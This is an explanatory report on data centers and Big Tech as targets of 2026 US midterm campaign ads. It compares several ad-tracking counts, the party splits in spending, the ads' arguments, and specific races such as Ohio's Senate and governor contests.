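# Big Tech and data centers as villains in the 2026 US midterm campaign: the Guardian's analysis and the evidence around it

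## What did the Guardian report in October 2026?

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections on November 3, the Guardian reported that hundreds of campaign ads attacking data centers had aired in the previous two months. Data centers are buildings full of computer servers, and the ones at issue here are mostly very large ones that technology companies build to train and run artificial intelligence. The newspaper also reported that Republicans and Democrats were calling each other pawns of the AI industry.

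From that statement alone, it is unclear whose data the Guardian used, what an ad had to contain to count as an attack, how many ads there were beyond "hundreds", how they split between the parties, and which ones the paper picked as examples.

The word "ad" is ambiguous. People who track political advertising distinguish a creative, which is one distinct ad however often it runs, from an airing, which is one showing of it on television. The Guardian almost certainly meant creatives. AdImpact (2026), a commercial firm that tracks political ads and estimates what campaigns spent on them, recorded 5,100 broadcast airings of data center ads in July and another 7,100 in August before the month ended. A few hundred airings over two months would have meant that the ads had nearly disappeared from television. A few hundred creatives is plausible, because NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers*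 (2026), which analyzed AdImpact's data, found 127 Democratic ads and 67 Republican ones between January and August, before the busiest weeks of the campaign.

The counting rule is harder to guess. AdImpact's staff review each ad and give it up to three issue tags, which record what the ad is about but not which side it takes. *Data centers have a political problem* (Miller, 2025), an article for the energy news service E&E News, reported that the industry had been paying for favorable ads since at least December 2025. If a count includes ads like those, the number of "ads about data centers" could differ somewhat from the number of "ads attacking data centers". The difference may be small, because most of the ads under the data center tag attacked the facilities or linked an opponent to them, according to AdImpact.

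Each party accused the other, but not necessarily equally often. In August, AdImpact attributed about 73 percent of broadcast spending on the subject to Democrats, while NPR, looking at a much larger pool of money, found the two parties nearly even.

Other reporting confirms that candidates from both parties made the accusation. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that in Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions over the summer branding Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", while in Wisconsin the Republican Tom Tiffany was calling his opponent "data center David Crowley". On October 22 the progressive news site Common Dreams published *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026), which also described both parties attacking data centers and the AI industry's influence. ("Big Tech" means the largest US technology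 companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but campaign ads often stretch the term to cover AI companies and their billionaire owners.) The article matches the Guardian's finding, but it is not a second count.

### What was at stake on November 3

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's term. In 2026 voters chose all of the House of Representatives, a third of the Senate, and many governors and other state officials. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress before the election, and Democrats needed a message that would win back at least one chamber.

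One explanation of why they settled on the technology industry comes from Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules for tech companies. Its pre-election analysis, *The AI Election* (2026), compares 2026 with 2018, when House Democrats won 41 seats by arguing that Republicans had done favors for health insurers at ordinary people's expense. The group argued that Big Tech had now taken the insurers' place, and that Republicans' own actions supported the charge. Tech companies wrote seven-figure checks for President Trump's inauguration and became the main funders of the new White House ballroom, and the House Republicans' 2025 budget gave the industry research tax breaks it had long sought while cutting health benefits.

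Tech Oversight found "tech accountability" messages in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, compared with only two Democratic ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. It counted only Democrats and their allies, so its figures can't be used to check the Republican side of the Guardian's finding. "Tech accountability" also covers much more than data centers, including child safety and the use of AI to deny health coverage. The group also argues that so many campaigns would not have bought such ads unless their polling and message testing had shown that they worked. That is a reasonable inference about what campaign consultants believed in the autumn of 2026, but it doesn't establish that they were right.

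Congress mattered to the AI industry because of a fight over who gets to regulate it. Republicans had planned to pass a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the advertising trade site PPC Land, reports that by the morning after the election Democrats had won the Senate and looked set to take the House, which upended those plans.

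Governors matter more directly because states issue many of the permits a data center needs. Brookings (2026), the Washington research institute, described how two sitting governors changed their positions under pressure. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, endorsed an "audit" of data center development. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had generally supported the projects, signed an executive order placing new rules on them after his Republican opponent attacked him as too friendly to tech firms. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reported that Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, proposed a "conditional moratorium", a temporary ban on new data centers under set conditions. Her Republican rival, Vivek Ramaswamy, wanted the companies to pay the power bills of people living nearby.

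### Why companies were building so many data centers

The building boom followed from the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022. Demand for chatbots and other generative AI products spread around the world, and these products need large amounts of computing power, first to train the model and then to answer each user's request. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to invest more than $700 billion in US data centers in 2026, according to Levy's Associated Press report, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026). Levy noted that few people had heard of a data center two years earlier.

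Buildings on this scale need huge tracts of land, so developers looked deeper in rural America. There they met opposition from an unusual alliance of conservative farmers and ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups, who all worried about water, pollution and the loss of farmland. Levy's example is Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building in New Mexico near the Mexican border. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the state's approval of wells that would supply the project with millions of gallons of water. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family and a Republican candidate for the county commission, described the same anxiety among farmers and ranchers in the drought-stricken state.

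The complaint was bipartisan, which helps explain why both parties could use it in their ads. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people's views depended largely on how close they lived to a data center, but that the buildings had also come to stand for the excesses of Silicon Valley. Few people ever see an AI model, but they can see a warehouse the size of several football fields near their homes, and they know that billionaires are paying for it.

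Trump was the most prominent politician to keep defending the projects. In August he said that any mayor or governor with a chance to land a big data center should want it for the jobs and tax revenue, Levy reported. His administration also argued that the US was competing with China for supremacy in AI. This was awkward for Republican candidates, who could attack a Democratic opponent for courting data centers even though the leader of their own party was the industry's biggest supporter.

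### Who may pay for campaign ads

Candidates' own campaign committees pay for ads, as do super PACs, some nonprofit groups, and party organizations such as the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans. Federal law limits how much any one donor may give to a candidate's committee, and the committee is responsible for what its ads contain. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate.

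Democratic campaign committees, which can take only capped donations, far outraised Republican ones in 2026, while Republicans were well ahead in funding for super PACs, which have no cap, according to Shultz (2026) in *Hard Reset Predicts 11 Crucial Midterm Races*, a newsletter hostile to the big tech donors. Shultz put Elon Musk's giving alone at more than $400 million.

AI companies and their investors also had their own super PACs. In June, a report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026) described two rival networks. Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million and worked through smaller super PACs such as Think Big and American Mission. Public First positioned itself in direct opposition to Leading the Future. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had announced $20 million for a nonprofit related to Public First that opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI rules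 without adequate federal safeguards. A campaign ad that mentioned "the AI industry" could therefore be referring to donors on either side.

These groups' ads often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), writing for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad from Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another ad in Koltai's collection promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

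AI money backed candidates in both parties, so a campaign that wanted to call its opponent a "pawn" of the industry had a fair chance of finding a link between them. But super PACs may not coordinate with candidates and can support one who never asked for help, so their spending is weak evidence of what the candidate has promised in return.

### From local fights to national ads

The first signs that data centers might influence elections came in November 2025. Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, and Democrat Mikie Sherrill won the governorship of New Jersey. In Georgia, Democrats took two seats from Republicans on the Public Service Commission, the elected body that regulates the rates of the state's main utility. Rising electricity bills were an issue in all three campaigns, and data centers came up largely as one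 reason for the increases.

Commentators on the left and right read the results in much the same way. Common Dreams' *Big Tech Ramps Up Propaganda Blitz As AI Data Centers Become Toxic* counted the issue among the factors in Democratic wins from New Jersey to Virginia. A conservative column in Blaze Media, *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard*, warned that Republicans could lose the midterms, perhaps even in red states, because Democrats had outmaneuvered them on data centers while Trump championed the boom. Both sources are opinionated. The elections show that a candidate could campaign on the issue and win, but they don't show that it decided the outcome, because Democrats had plenty of other things to run on that year. The industry still took the results seriously. By mid-December, Miller found, tech companies and lobbyists were spending millions of dollars to change the public's mind.

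Public opinion on data centers was about evenly split in September 2025, according to Brookings. PBS cited polling that put opposition at 49 percent in early 2026 and 61 percent by the summer. In a March opinion piece for the Guardian, the security writer Bruce Schneier still described AI as an issue that was about to arrive. The piece appears on his site as *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier, 2026). In March, opposition was still mostly local, centered on zoning meetings and county boards.

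Candidates turned against data centers along with their voters. Brookings described a Washington Post study of political candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, in which comments about data centers went from mostly positive to heavily negative. Both parties shifted, but Republicans' posts were more negative, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Democrats raised the issue and Republicans copied them late. Democratic strategists had spent a year looking for a villain to campaign against. The Bulwark, a center-right news site critical of Trump, reported that they tried Musk for a while, then health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., before finding that data centers were their best target.

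The surge in advertising began in July. An early ad came from Paige Cognetti, a Democrat challenging Representative Rob Bresnahan in northeastern Pennsylvania, where developers plan data centers and new high-voltage lines. Her 30-second spot demanded that Big Tech pay its own way, stop hiding behind nondisclosure agreements and hire local union labor, or else "get out". Fortune (2026) reported that the first two weeks on air cost about $200,000. AdImpact tracked 42 different broadcast ads about data centers in the first six months of the year and 55 in July and August. Those two months also account for roughly four fifths of the approximately 15,000 airings the firm had recorded by then.

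By August 19, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had sent the leading AI companies a private memo warning that data centers were endangering Husted's seat in Ohio, and that if he lost and data centers were blamed, politicians elsewhere would refuse to support the next project, according to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026). The committee was also asking people with money for help, so it had reason to overstate the danger.

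At the end of August, *Data center backlash scrambles US midterm politics*, an Agence France-Presse story in Hürriyet Daily News, reported television ads about data centers in at least 21 contests across 18 states. A month later, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, reported that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers that year.

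The Guardian's two months fall in the steepest part of this climb. NPR had put spending on ads that mention data centers at just over $45 million through August. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, an Axios report (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026), put the total at $173 million on October 31. If the two figures are comparable, campaigns and outside groups spent nearly three quarters of the money in September and October. *The Midterm Campaigns’ Closing Arguments* (The Big Picture and Beeton, 2026) cites AdImpact projections that political advertising of all kinds would reach $11.6 billion by Election Day. Data center ads would make up about 1.5 percent of that.

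## How many data center ads ran, and who paid for them?

Published totals for spending on data center ads in 2026 range from $3.26 million to $173 million. Part of the gap is due to growth in spending in the autumn. The rest comes from differences in which media, races and months were counted, and in how much an ad had to mention data centers to be included.

### How trackers count political ads

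Tracking firms detect ads largely with software. MediaRadar, for example, recognizes ads on local radio by matching audio patterns. *Understanding the Message(s)* (Ridout, Fowler and Franz, 2025), a study of television advertising in the 2024 election, used records from the firm Vivvix/CMAG, which list every ad on broadcast television in all 210 US media markets, with the date, time and station. AdImpact covers the same 210 markets and keeps a catalog of more than 1.6 million distinct ads, both commercial and political.

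Streaming ads are harder to count. *CTV Integration*, an AdImpact product brief about the 2022 elections, describes the firm's method. Software compares what appears on a panel of about 20 million smart TVs with the firm's library of ads from ordinary television. AdImpact then uses a model to estimate, market by market, how often viewers saw each ad and what it cost. The comparison might have missed ads that ran only on streaming, at least in 2022. A growing part of any total depends on modeling, because streaming's share of spending has risen. Streaming took just under 14 percent of political ad spending in 2022, according to the brief, and more than 27 percent of ad spending in House, Senate and governor's races by June 2026, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). The project, an academic group that tracks political advertising,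 now gets its data from AdImpact.

Ridout and colleagues took their cost figures for ordinary television and radio ads from files that stations submit to the Federal Communications Commission. Meta and Google publish their own libraries of political ads. The price of an airing varies with the market and the time slot, so one side can spend more than the other without airing more ads. In the 2024 presidential race, the two sides aired almost exactly the same number of broadcast ads after July 22, but the pro-Harris ads cost about $32 million more.

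AdImpact transcribes the audio of each ad and lets clients search the text. A search for "data center" finds every ad in which somebody says the words, even in passing, but misses ads that only show them on screen. The Wesleyan Media Project gives the same warning about its own keyword counts.

Issue tags are stricter than a text search because an ad can carry only three. If an ad spends most of its thirty seconds on corruption, taxes and Trump, and blames data centers for high bills in one line, a reviewer may have no tag left for data centers. A text search would still find the ad.

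AdImpact also records tone, which is easy to misread. Ridout and colleagues call an ad positive if it mentions only the candidate it supports, an attack if it mentions only the opponent, and a contrast ad if it mentions both. By that definition, an ad in which a candidate promises to stop data centers is positive if it doesn't mention an opponent. This probably explains why negative ads made up well under half of the spending in AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), the August blog post that many later articles relied on, even though most of the ads attacked data centers or the politicians who had supported them. The firm found about $2 million in negative ads against Jon Husted, the Ohio senator, and put that at 72 percent of all negative data center messaging. That implies about $2.8 million in negative ads, out of the $7.6 million that advertisers had spent on the subject.

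### The counts side by side

The Absecon Group, a public affairs and political strategy firm, produced a count in addition to those from AdImpact, NPR, Axios and Tech Oversight. Greenwood reported Absecon's results on digital ads.

| Count | Period | Races | Media | Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdImpact, August post | 2026 cycle to August | All levels, down to county office | Broadcast television | Data centers among up to three issue tags | $7.6 million, about 15,000 airings |
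| NPR, from AdImpact data | January to August | Governor, House and Senate, primaries included | Not stated | Any mention of data centers | Over $45 million |
| Otterbein and Thompson, from AdImpact data | General election, to October 31 | Includes state legislatures | Not stated | Ads "about data centers" | $173 million |
| Tech Oversight | July 1 to October 30 | Governor, House and Senate | Broadcast television and radio, Meta, Google | Any of several technology terms | 136 races, about $60 million |
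| Absecon Group, in Greenwood | 2026 to late September | All levels, down to city council | Meta and Google platforms | Any mention of data centers | 717 campaigns, $3.26 million |

NPR's total is six times AdImpact's own, though both come from AdImpact's data for nearly the same months. The gap is probably mostly due to AdImpact's post covering only broadcast television. Broadcast took 43 percent of ad spending in House, Senate and governor's races through mid-June, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. If data center ads followed the same pattern, about $19 million of NPR's $45 million went to broadcast stations, which is still roughly $12 million more than AdImpact's total.

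Much of the remainder probably comes from the tagging rule. NPR found $12.8 million spent on nine ads in the Georgia governor's race, and more than $2.5 million on one ad for Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida. None of the sponsors appears on AdImpact's list of top advertisers, where $292,000 was enough for sixth place. Even if only 43 percent of the Georgia money went to broadcast stations, the ads there would have averaged about $600,000 each in broadcast spending. Six of the nine attacked Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, and used data centers to support allegations of corruption against him. A reviewer limited to three tags could easily have used them all on other subjects.

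AdImpact's post also included races that NPR left out, such as the Pennsylvania state senate race of Tom Jones, the fourth-largest advertiser in the post. So the tagging rule may have removed more than $12 million.

The $173 million in Otterbein and Thompson also comes from AdImpact, but they don't say which media it covers or which rule the firm applied. AdImpact probably didn't use its August method, because that would mean spending had grown more than twentyfold in little over two months. The figure is more likely a total for all media and all mentions, like NPR's.

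Even then, NPR's total includes primaries and the $173 million does not. If nearly all of Georgia's $12.8 million was spent on primaries, no more than about $32 million of NPR's total went to the general election. Campaigns and outside groups would then have spent the other $140 million or so in September and October. That is over four fifths of the $173 million, somewhat more than subtracting NPR's full total would give.

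Political advertising of every kind surges after Labor Day, so the dollar total for almost any subject would have risen in September. Senate races alone drew nearly $500 million between September 8 and September 27, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026). Data centers probably took up a larger share of the advertising too, but the published numbers can't quite settle that. In August AdImpact put data centers at 0.25 percent of issue-tagged spending and ranked them 43rd of 78 issues, between foreign policy and fundraising. The $173 million reported in October is about 1.5 percent of all projected political advertising. The two percentages use different rules and different denominators, so they don't establish a sixfold increase.

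The number of ads rose more steadily than spending. NPR found a handful of ads mentioning data centers in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. These monthly counts add up to far more than NPR's total of 194 Democratic and Republican ads, presumably because an ad was counted in every month it ran.

Tech Oversight looked for a wider range of messages than anyone else but reported a much smaller sum than Axios. Its staff searched the closed captions of broadcast television and radio for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online" near a "paid for by" disclaimer, then checked each match by hand. They also searched the Meta and Google ad libraries. The group had no access to AdImpact's data, its monitoring service misses some stations and all streaming, and Google's library can't be searched by keyword. It acknowledges that it must have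 missed ads. It gives its $60 million figure "by some estimates" and names no source. Its count of races is more useful because the group reviewed each ad and links to one from every campaign it tracked.

Absecon's dollar total is small because digital ads can be very cheap. Most of the 717 campaigns spent less than $500, Greenwood reported, while eight spent more than $100,000. The top five spent 43 percent of the money, led by Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign in Ohio with $437,238. Absecon's data therefore show how widely the subject had spread among candidates, including those running for county commissions and city councils whom a television tracker would miss, but they don't reliably show how often voters saw the ads.

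The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) covers ads that campaigns made or altered with AI tools. The project had found at least 164 of them by early September. These ads could be about any subject, so the $80 million isn't a measure of spending on data center ads.

### Why the party split changes from count to count

Democrats ran more data center ads than Republicans by every measure except one, NPR's total for money.

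| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic-to-Republican ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, January to August (NPR) | Over $21 million | Over $22 million | About 1 to 1 |
| Digital campaigns (Absecon, in Greenwood) | 342 | 236 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Ads, January to August (NPR) | 127 | 67 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Broadcast spending to August (AdImpact) | 73% | 26% | 2.8 to 1 |
| Races with technology messages (Tech Oversight) | 125 | 28 | 4.5 to 1 |
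| General election spending (Otterbein and Thompson) | $140 million | $28 million | 5 to 1 |

NPR probably found a near tie because Republicans were attacking each other in primaries. Its party totals sort money by the party of the candidate it supported, so an ad that helps one Republican beat another counts as Republican spending. The Georgia numbers support this explanation. More than half of the Republican spending NPR found was in Georgia, where the governor's race drew more money for data center ads than any other race. The ads against Jones ran during the race for the Republican nomination, which Jones lost in a June runoff to Rick Jackson, a healthcare billionaire. One of the groups behind the ads, Georgians for Integrity, had been attacking Jones since 2025.

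Georgia accounted for about 30 percent of all data center ad spending, or some $13.5 million. Democrats can't have spent much more than $2 million there, so they must have spent at least $18 million elsewhere. Republicans spent at most about $11 million outside Georgia. The parties are tied when Georgia is included, but without it Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to two. The difference is due to a single nomination fight in Georgia.

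Georgia's governor's race was also unusually expensive. By mid-June it had drawn more than $162 million in ads, nearly all of it for Republicans, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Data center ads came to about 8 percent of that. NPR's totals therefore don't show that Republicans across the country cared as much about the subject as Democrats did.

Late Democratic spending accounts for the rest of the change. Democrats had spent about $21 million by the end of August and $140 million in the general election by the end of October. Even if every dollar of the earlier sum was general election money, they spent about $119 million in two months, nearly six times as much as in the previous eight. Republican spending rose as well. Depending on how much of their money outside Georgia went to primaries, Republicans spent between $17 million and $28 million in September and October. Democrats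 therefore outspent them by somewhere between four to one and seven to one in the final stretch. (This assumes that NPR and Axios received roughly comparable data from AdImpact, and the Axios total includes at least one state legislative race.)

Democrats had this lead even though pro-Republican ad spending exceeded pro-Democratic spending in eight of the nine Senate races with at least $20 million in ads in September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. In Ohio, only 36 percent of the spending favored Brown. Republicans could have afforded many more data center ads but mostly bought other kinds. A Republican operative told NPR anonymously that the party wasn't commenting publicly on data centers because views within it varied.

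The parties differ less in their number of candidates than in their spending. Greenwood lists 342 Democratic campaigns with digital ads, 236 Republican ones and 58 that were independent, third-party or nonpartisan. Those add up to 636, not 717. Since 636 is also the number of campaigns that criticized data centers or called for more regulation, the party figures probably describe only the critics. If so, more than a third of the candidates who paid for digital ads against data centers were Republicans, while their president was urging states to build more.

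Tech Oversight wrote about Democratic strategy but also logged Republican campaigns, so its figures give a rough idea of how often both parties raised technology in the same race. It found technology messages from Democrats in 125 races and from Republicans in 28, but only 136 races in all, so both parties must have used them in 17. Those 17 were seven of the 19 governor's races in its count, nine of the 100 House races and one of the 17 Senate races. The Philadelphia Inquirer had already reported in August that both parties were airing data center ads in the races for governor of Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Florida. Mutual accusation of the kind the Guardian described was therefore fairly common in governor's races and rare in Senate races, though in some of the 17 races the parties may have been talking about different technology issues.

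### Candidates and outside groups

Four of the six largest advertisers in AdImpact's August post were candidates. Brown had spent the most, $2.4 million, almost a third of the total spending in the post. The other two advertisers were outside groups. Believe in Wisconsin, which supported the Democrat David Crowley for governor, had spent $926,000, and Come and Take It PAC had spent $292,000.

Outside groups may have paid for a larger share of data center ads by the autumn, since they paid for most Senate advertising overall. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, they accounted for more than 77 percent of ad spending in the Ohio race and more than 82 percent in Texas between September 8 and September 27. But no published count divides the $173 million between candidates and groups. A large ad campaign about data centers could also have helped or hurt a candidate who never mentioned them.

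Before September, most of the ad money went to races for governor. NPR found about $32 million in those races, $8 million in House races and $5.3 million in Senate races. That fits the states' role in issuing permits. Georgia inflates the total for governor's races, but they would still lead without it.

### Where the ads ran

Otterbein and Thompson found that over half of the general election money, about $95 million, went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Texas came fifth with more than $11 million. All other states together received about $67 million.

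Ad spending seems to have followed competitive elections more than data centers. Pennsylvania had 16 data centers in operation and another 273 planned, according to figures from the market intelligence company Cleanview cited by Axios. Ohio had 80 in operation and 140 planned. Texas had the most planned data centers in the country but ranked fifth for ad spending, and Virginia, which also had more planned than Pennsylvania, was not among the top states for spending. Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania are swing states in presidential elections, and Ohio had one of the year's closest Senate races. Campaigns in these states could also point to local construction, so the two explanations overlap.

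Ohio was the most one-sided state. Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads there, a fifth of their national total, and Republicans spent nothing. That sum covered every Ohio race over the whole general election. Ads of all kinds supporting Brown cost more, about $33 million, in less than three weeks of September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. In Texas, ads in the Senate race cost nearly $113 million over the same period, about ten times what advertisers spent on data center ads in the state during the general election.

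Data center ads were much more concentrated in some small races. Campaigns and groups spent over $4 million on them in a single state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, according to Otterbein and Thompson, which rivaled the totals in some of the top contests for governor and Senate. The parties spent about the same amount in that race, unlike in Ohio. Residents of Montgomery County, in the same region, had rebelled against a planned cluster of data centers.

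### Ads in favor of data centers

AdImpact told Axios it could not identify any commercial that made an overtly positive case for data centers. Yet its August post had described one, a spot from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas that praised the expansion and linked it to Governor Greg Abbott. Perhaps AdImpact searched only some of its library for Axios, or no longer counted the Texas spot as part of the general election. "Almost entirely negative" is therefore safer than "entirely negative", and Absecon's count supports the weaker wording. Greenwood reported that ten of the 685 campaigns that took a clear position in their digital ads defended data centers. Critics accounted for more than 99 percent of the digital spending.

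These totals may leave out the industry's own advertising, because a corporate ad that mentions no candidate isn't a campaign ad. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta spent more than $6 million in late 2025 on a folksy campaign to improve the image of data centers. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, announced plans at the end of August to spend millions of dollars in support of data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Candidates almost never argued for data centers themselves, but voters in those three states may have heard more in favor of them than the counts of campaign ads suggest.

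### What the counts cannot show

Three of the five counts rest on AdImpact's data. Any error in the firm's cost estimates or streaming model would affect both NPR's and Axios's reports of heavy spending, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other. Tech Oversight and Absecon gathered their own material. Their results agree with AdImpact's on the direction of the ads and on which party ran more of them, but can't be used to check its dollar totals.

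Those totals also count an ad's full cost toward every subject that qualifies. A $600,000 ad with one line about data centers adds $600,000 to the data center total, just as a $600,000 ad entirely about data centers would. Counting mentions therefore overstates how much campaigns said about data centers, while counting tags leaves out some of what they said.

The counts also don't cover everything in the Guardian's finding. Most would miss an ad that called a candidate a pawn of AI billionaires but never said "data center." Such an ad might instead be counted among ads about government ethics, which were unusually common in 2026. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026), about 30 percent of pro-Democratic airings in Senate races between September 7 and October 11 mentioned the subject, compared with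 6 percent of pro-Republican ones. In House races the figures were 28 and 19 percent, though a computer classified those ads from the audio alone and the numbers may change after human review. It is unknown how many of these ads were about technology companies.

The Wesleyan figures are shares of airings over the same weeks of each election year, so they can show that a subject became more prominent. No one has published a similar series for data centers. The closest evidence is the project's finding that cost of living and taxes were the leading issues in congressional ads in September. That finding doesn't fully separate the subjects, because many data center ads were also about electricity bills.

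Press attention is an unreliable guide to how much campaigns advertise on a subject. Trump's 2024 ads about transgender people became famous, partly because they ran during the World Series and other prime-time sports. Ridout and colleagues found that he focused on the subject for only a few weeks in early October, and that both candidates advertised mostly about the economy and taxes for much of the campaign. Their study also gives a reason not to predict election results from ad spending, since Democrats heavily outspent Republicans on congressional ads in the fall of 2024 but lost ground in the Senate and failed to win the House.

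## What did the ads say, and how did each party accuse the other?

Campaigns made five main arguments against data centers: they raise electricity bills, rich companies get tax breaks for building them, they use up land and water, politicians favor them because of donors, and construction should pause. Many ads combined several of these arguments. Nobody has published a count of ads by argument, but Tech Oversight found that campaigns most often linked Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or to a corrupt Washington.

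### The arguments in the ads

Both parties linked data centers to rising electricity bills. In Texas, an ad for Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic nominee for governor, opens with someone asking a chatbot why their electric bill is going up. The chatbot blames the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026). In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola told viewers that Big Tech's data centers were pushing up their bills. In Florida, a committee supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor promised he would protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates". In Egan's *Data Centers Are Suddenly Everywhere in Democratic Campaigns*, the Democratic pollster Zac McCrary says this worked because voters were already angry about utility bills and data centers gave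 them a target.

The tax-break ads usually named a politician and a company or billionaire. In one ad, Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Ohio, said a company was building one of the world's largest data centers in Wood County because his opponent "gave away $2.5 billion". Tech Oversight's collection includes an ad attacking Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for supporting tax giveaways to Meta and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Another linked Representative Eli Crane of Arizona to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and to "data center handouts".

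Ads about land tended to be local. William Lawrence, a Democrat running for the House in Michigan, warned in a campaign video that billionaires wanted to turn "this whole field" into a data center. David Jolly, the Democratic nominee for governor of Florida, said in one of his first general election ads that people didn't want "crime or data centers" in their neighborhoods.

Water came up less in the ads that reporters quoted, even though Washington Post reporter Clara Ence Morse told PBS that voters' biggest concern was the environment, including water, pollution and land use. The ads may therefore have focused more on bills and taxes than voters' complaints did. One likely reason is that everyone in a television market pays for electricity, but only some live near a proposed site.

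The ads about donors, which didn't have to mention data centers, came closest to the "pawn" accusation that the Guardian described. One attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate in North Carolina, over support from AI super PACs. Another tied Governor Joe Lombardo of Nevada to Elon Musk and President Trump's other billionaire donors. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Texas, ran an ad about tech donations to his opponent, Attorney General Ken Paxton.

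Few politicians of either party supported a moratorium on data centers in early June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Democrats were divided because some construction unions wanted the jobs, and because the industry had spent millions attacking political opponents. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, imposed the country's first statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" (very large) data centers. In August, Republican Chuck Gray won the primary for Wyoming's open House seat after promising in ads to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, Axios reported. Most candidates who attacked data centers did not call for a ban.

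### Democrats against Republicans

**Brown and Husted, Ohio Senate.** Brown began attacking Senator Jon Husted over data centers in July, after some initial reluctance, according to Signal Ohio. His first ad accused Husted of spending years as lieutenant governor "aggressively recruiting data centers" (WOSU, 2026). It also said he cut "sweetheart tax deals" and sped up approvals while residents' electricity bills exploded. It ended by asking whom Husted was really working for.

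Husted did champion data centers as lieutenant governor, and he backed the state's sales tax break for building them. He told an interviewer that his position was "not really a shift" because he had always wanted the companies to pay local property taxes, NPR reported. But his position has shifted, at least on taxes. *Ohio's U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that he said Ohio should stop awarding the tax break, and quotes him saying the companies had "earned that backlash" by failing to explain the benefits. His spokesperson said local leaders should decide what gets built.

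In the Senate, Husted sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to keep households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades for data centers. It failed to pass, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). But neither he nor any other Republican made this case in ads, so television viewers saw Brown's accusation repeatedly without a paid reply. WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat* (2026) reported in late August that people in Ohio politics were talking about little else.

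Brown also had a history with the industry. Donaldson found that he had celebrated Amazon's data center investments in central Ohio a decade earlier. His first ad proposed nothing. A couple of weeks before it, however, he had told an interviewer that Ohio should end the tax break, and that the data centers themselves should limit their water use and avoid passing higher electricity costs on to consumers. He was also breaking with the building trades unions, which represent construction workers and strongly support the industry. David Niven, a political scientist who once wrote speeches for a Democratic governor, told Signal Ohio that Brown had "reached a point where he's trying to win this election".

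Brown's ad left out that Republican state legislators had voted in 2025 to end the tax break, and that the Republican governor, Mike DeWine, had vetoed the repeal. Husted had supported the tax break, but his party was already split over it a year before the ad.

**Acton and Ramaswamy, Ohio governor.** When Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee, released her plan for a conditional moratorium in July, she said Ohio could not trust Vivek Ramaswamy to protect communities from "his fellow big-tech billionaires", OPB reported. Ramaswamy, a Republican, had said the year before that he wanted friendlier regulation for anyone building "an AI data center or Bitcoin mining firm or whatever".

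In August Ramaswamy released an "Ohioans-first data center pledge" that called for new legislation and a moratorium until it passed. He said the industry had "badly failed to earn the trust" of Ohioans and that, of the concerns he heard from them, only property taxes ranked higher. Both nominees now supported some form of moratorium, so Acton's remaining attack was mostly about trust. The umbrella political group for Ohio's building trades had endorsed Ramaswamy, although its leader had told legislators in June not to make the state less attractive to data centers.

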